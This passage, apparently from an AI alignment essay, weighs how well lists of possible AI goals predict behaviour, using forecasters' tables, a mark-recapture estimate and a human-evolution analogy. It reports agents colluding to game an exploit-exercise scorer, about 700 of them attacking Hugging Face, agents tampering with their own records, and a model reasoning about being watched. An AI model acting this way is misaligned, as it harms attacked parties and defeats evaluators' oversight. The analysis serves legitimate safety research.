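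| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers' written rules say | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including generally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Total | 260% | 250% | 250% |

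The totals exceed 100% because a system can have several kinds of goal at once. Each forecaster expected about two and a half of the six kinds to matter. All three gave at least a 50% chance to "other", which includes ideas a system absorbs from science fiction, moral views it reaches by reasoning, and anything the forecasters hadn't thought of.

Kokotajlo also gives examples of proxies. Learning things, gathering resources and escaping repetitive situations are useful for many tasks, so a system might come to want them for their own sake and develop something like curiosity, greed or boredom. A system trained on thousands of video games might want to make any score counter go up, even one that somebody had added to its office chat program as a joke.

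Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* mentions three proposals: that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, that they will have a mixture of habits that depend on the situation, and that they may have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Its main point is that a system of any of these kinds could behave very well in training.

The evidence from 2025 about what trained systems want is hard to interpret. A paper on deceptive behaviour that OpenAI published that year included a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The half-garbled text mentioned a goal of being deployed and the possibility that someone was watching. A wish to stay in use would fit Kokotajlo's category of generally useful goals, since a system can pursue almost any goal better if people keep running it. But the text is so strange that it might mean very little.

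The Hugging Face case is clearer. OpenAI had given its agents exercises from a set called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

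METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. The agents were trying to learn how to fool the check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check into the scorer, so the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

This matches an entry on the list. Kokotajlo had described a system that tries to do whatever would score well even when nobody is training it, and these agents were taking a test. But the forecasters had disagreed about that entry, with estimates from 5% to 50%. The prediction was also broad, since the list did not mention attacking another company to study a scorer. It is also uncertain whether the agents had learned to want high scores for their own sake, because they had been asked to complete an exercise and may have been following that instruction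 far too persistently.

METR's investigators also found that many agents seemed inclined to help their "peers" in general, which fits the list less well. Some risked ruining their own exercise to run experiments whose results would be useful to the others. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had written an earlier report on how AI systems might learn to seek reward, which Kokotajlo used in describing Agent-3. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) names this altruism among five things she had been very wrong about. Another was the agents' aim, since she had expected them to be after the answers.

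Helping one's peers could be classed as "other", or as a distorted version of a rule about being helpful. But anything can be classed as "other", so putting it there afterwards doesn't show that the list predicted it. Helping peers might also not be a separate goal. An agent that expected the group's discoveries to help with its own exercise would have had a selfish reason to cooperate, although Cotra says that agents often helped when it brought them no particular benefit. "Recruiters" pressured other agents, and looked for those with little of their budget left.

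| Reported motive | Place on the 2025 list | How specific was the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring well by any means | "Reward, or a high score" | Named, with estimates of 5% to 50% |
| Learning how the scorer works | A step towards a high score | Not named |
| Helping other agents at a cost to oneself | "Other" at best | Not named |
| Staying in use | "Generally useful goals" | Covered by the category, and the evidence is weak |

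The list did about as well as a good list of human drives would have. It included the main motive in general terms but missed at least one tendency that mattered. Two or three reported motives are too few to score it, and nobody has checked how many of its other entries are wrong.

### Estimating what two lists leave out

If developers can't write a complete list of goals, they might still want to know how incomplete it is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. Developers can similarly make two lists of goals and see how many goals appear on both.

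Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two teams work separately. One lists 20 possible goals, the other lists 15, and 12 goals are on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 20 goals, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the goals there are, then its 15 goals are 60% of the total, and the total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The two lists together name 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different goals, so about two are missing from both.

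This method works only if each team was equally likely to think of any goal, and one team's finding a goal didn't make the other more likely to find it. Neither condition is realistic, because some goals are obvious to everyone and others occur to almost nobody. Suppose there are 40 goals, 21 of them obvious and 19 obscure. The first team lists 18 obvious goals and 2 obscure ones, and the second lists 14 obvious and 1 obscure. If each team's choices within the two groups are random, the lists will share on average 18 × 14 / 21 = 12 obvious goals and about 0.1 obscure ones. The lists then look the same as before, with 20 and 15 entries and 12 in common. The estimate is still 25 goals, which implies that both teams missed 2, but they actually missed 17.

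| | If all goals are equally easy to think of | If 19 of them are obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Goals on the two lists | 20 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| On both | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 25 | 25 |
| Real total | 25 | 40 |
| Missing from both lists | 2 | 17 |

Blind spots that the teams share make the estimate too low, and this error cannot be detected from the lists. The teams probably share many, because people who write such lists read one another's work. Kokotajlo also asked several AI models for their estimates, and three of them assigned 10% to 35% to "other", well below the human forecasters' figures. But the models had read his document first, and he warns against taking their answers seriously. The three models were also trained on much the same text, so their estimates are not independent.

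False alarms cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team lists goals that no system would ever acquire, the other team will often leave them out, which makes both lists look less complete than they are. The estimate is safest read as a rough minimum for how many goals people could think of, not as a count of the goals a system might have.

### Listing broad goals and testing each one

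Someone who accepts all this can still conclude from the human case that developers should list possible goals in broad terms, then test each one in conditions where pursuing it would lead to different behaviour from what they intended. Even an incomplete list can help them choose tests. In the coin game, "goes to the end of the level" suggests moving the coin, and "goes to anything yellow" suggests putting a yellow gem somewhere else. Once a test has found a proxy, developers can add similar situations to training, and the coin game needed very few of them.

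The method would have caught several of the famous surprises in early humans if the observer could have run experiments on them, as Ev could. Ev tested her early humans only on the savannah, where sweet things nearly always contained energy and sex could always lead to children.

| Human surprise | Broad entry on the list | Test under new conditions | Would the test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
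| Sucralose | Sweet taste | Offer something sweet that has no energy | Yes |
| Contraception | Sexual desire | Let people have sex without conceiving | Yes |
| Fewer children in return for status | Respect | Make respect and children compete | Probably |
| Ice cream | Energy-rich food | Offer many mixtures of sugar and fat | Only that people like such mixtures |
| Foot-binding | Looking impressive | Raise several groups apart | Only that customs would differ |
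| Chess | Play and respect | Give people spare time | Only that they would invent games |
| Music | None | None | No, but watching people would have |

Testing can also reveal a drive that isn't on the list, as the comparison of sugar with an artificial sweetener did for the gut signal in mice. Watching can too, as the last row shows. An observer like Belrose's anthropologist could have added singing and beads to her list by watching early humans, without any theory of why they liked them. METR's investigators found the agents' helpfulness towards their peers in a similar way, by reading what the agents wrote.

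Some surprises come from combinations of drives, which take more tests to find. For example, a person takes an appetite drug because her hunger conflicts with her wish to be thin. If developers listed 20 possible goals for an AI, they would need 20 tests to try each one separately, 190 to try every pair, and 1,140 to try every group of three. They would have to choose which conflicts were likely to matter.

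Anyone listing an AI's proxy goals would also have to choose the right level of detail. If OpenAI's staff had expected what Cotra expected, they might have written "wants the answers", made sure no answers were within reach, and concluded the agents were safe. But the agents already had the answers and would still have had a reason to attack. The broader entry "wants to score well, by whatever means" would have given the staff a reason to test the agents on an impossible exercise, which OpenAI did by accident.

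Carlsmith adds that a list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A system can behave oddly in some situations without doing so in the ones that matter, or without its oddness leading it to seize power. He compares this with image classifiers, which will mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone alters the picture in just the right way. If an AI system acquired something like a pleasure in humming, leaving it off the list would do no harm. The original argument's conclusion is that a list will omit goals that *matter*, and the human case can't show how often an omitted goal would matter.

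The method works badly if the system can tell when someone is testing it. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% successfully did so on a small scale. The tampering was aimed at an automated scorer, but Cotra thinks the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they had been concerned about being investigated. "Will behave well only when watched" can go on the list like any other goal, but to test for it, developers would need a test that the system mistakes for a real situation, and they would have to keep producing new tests as systems got better at recognizing them.
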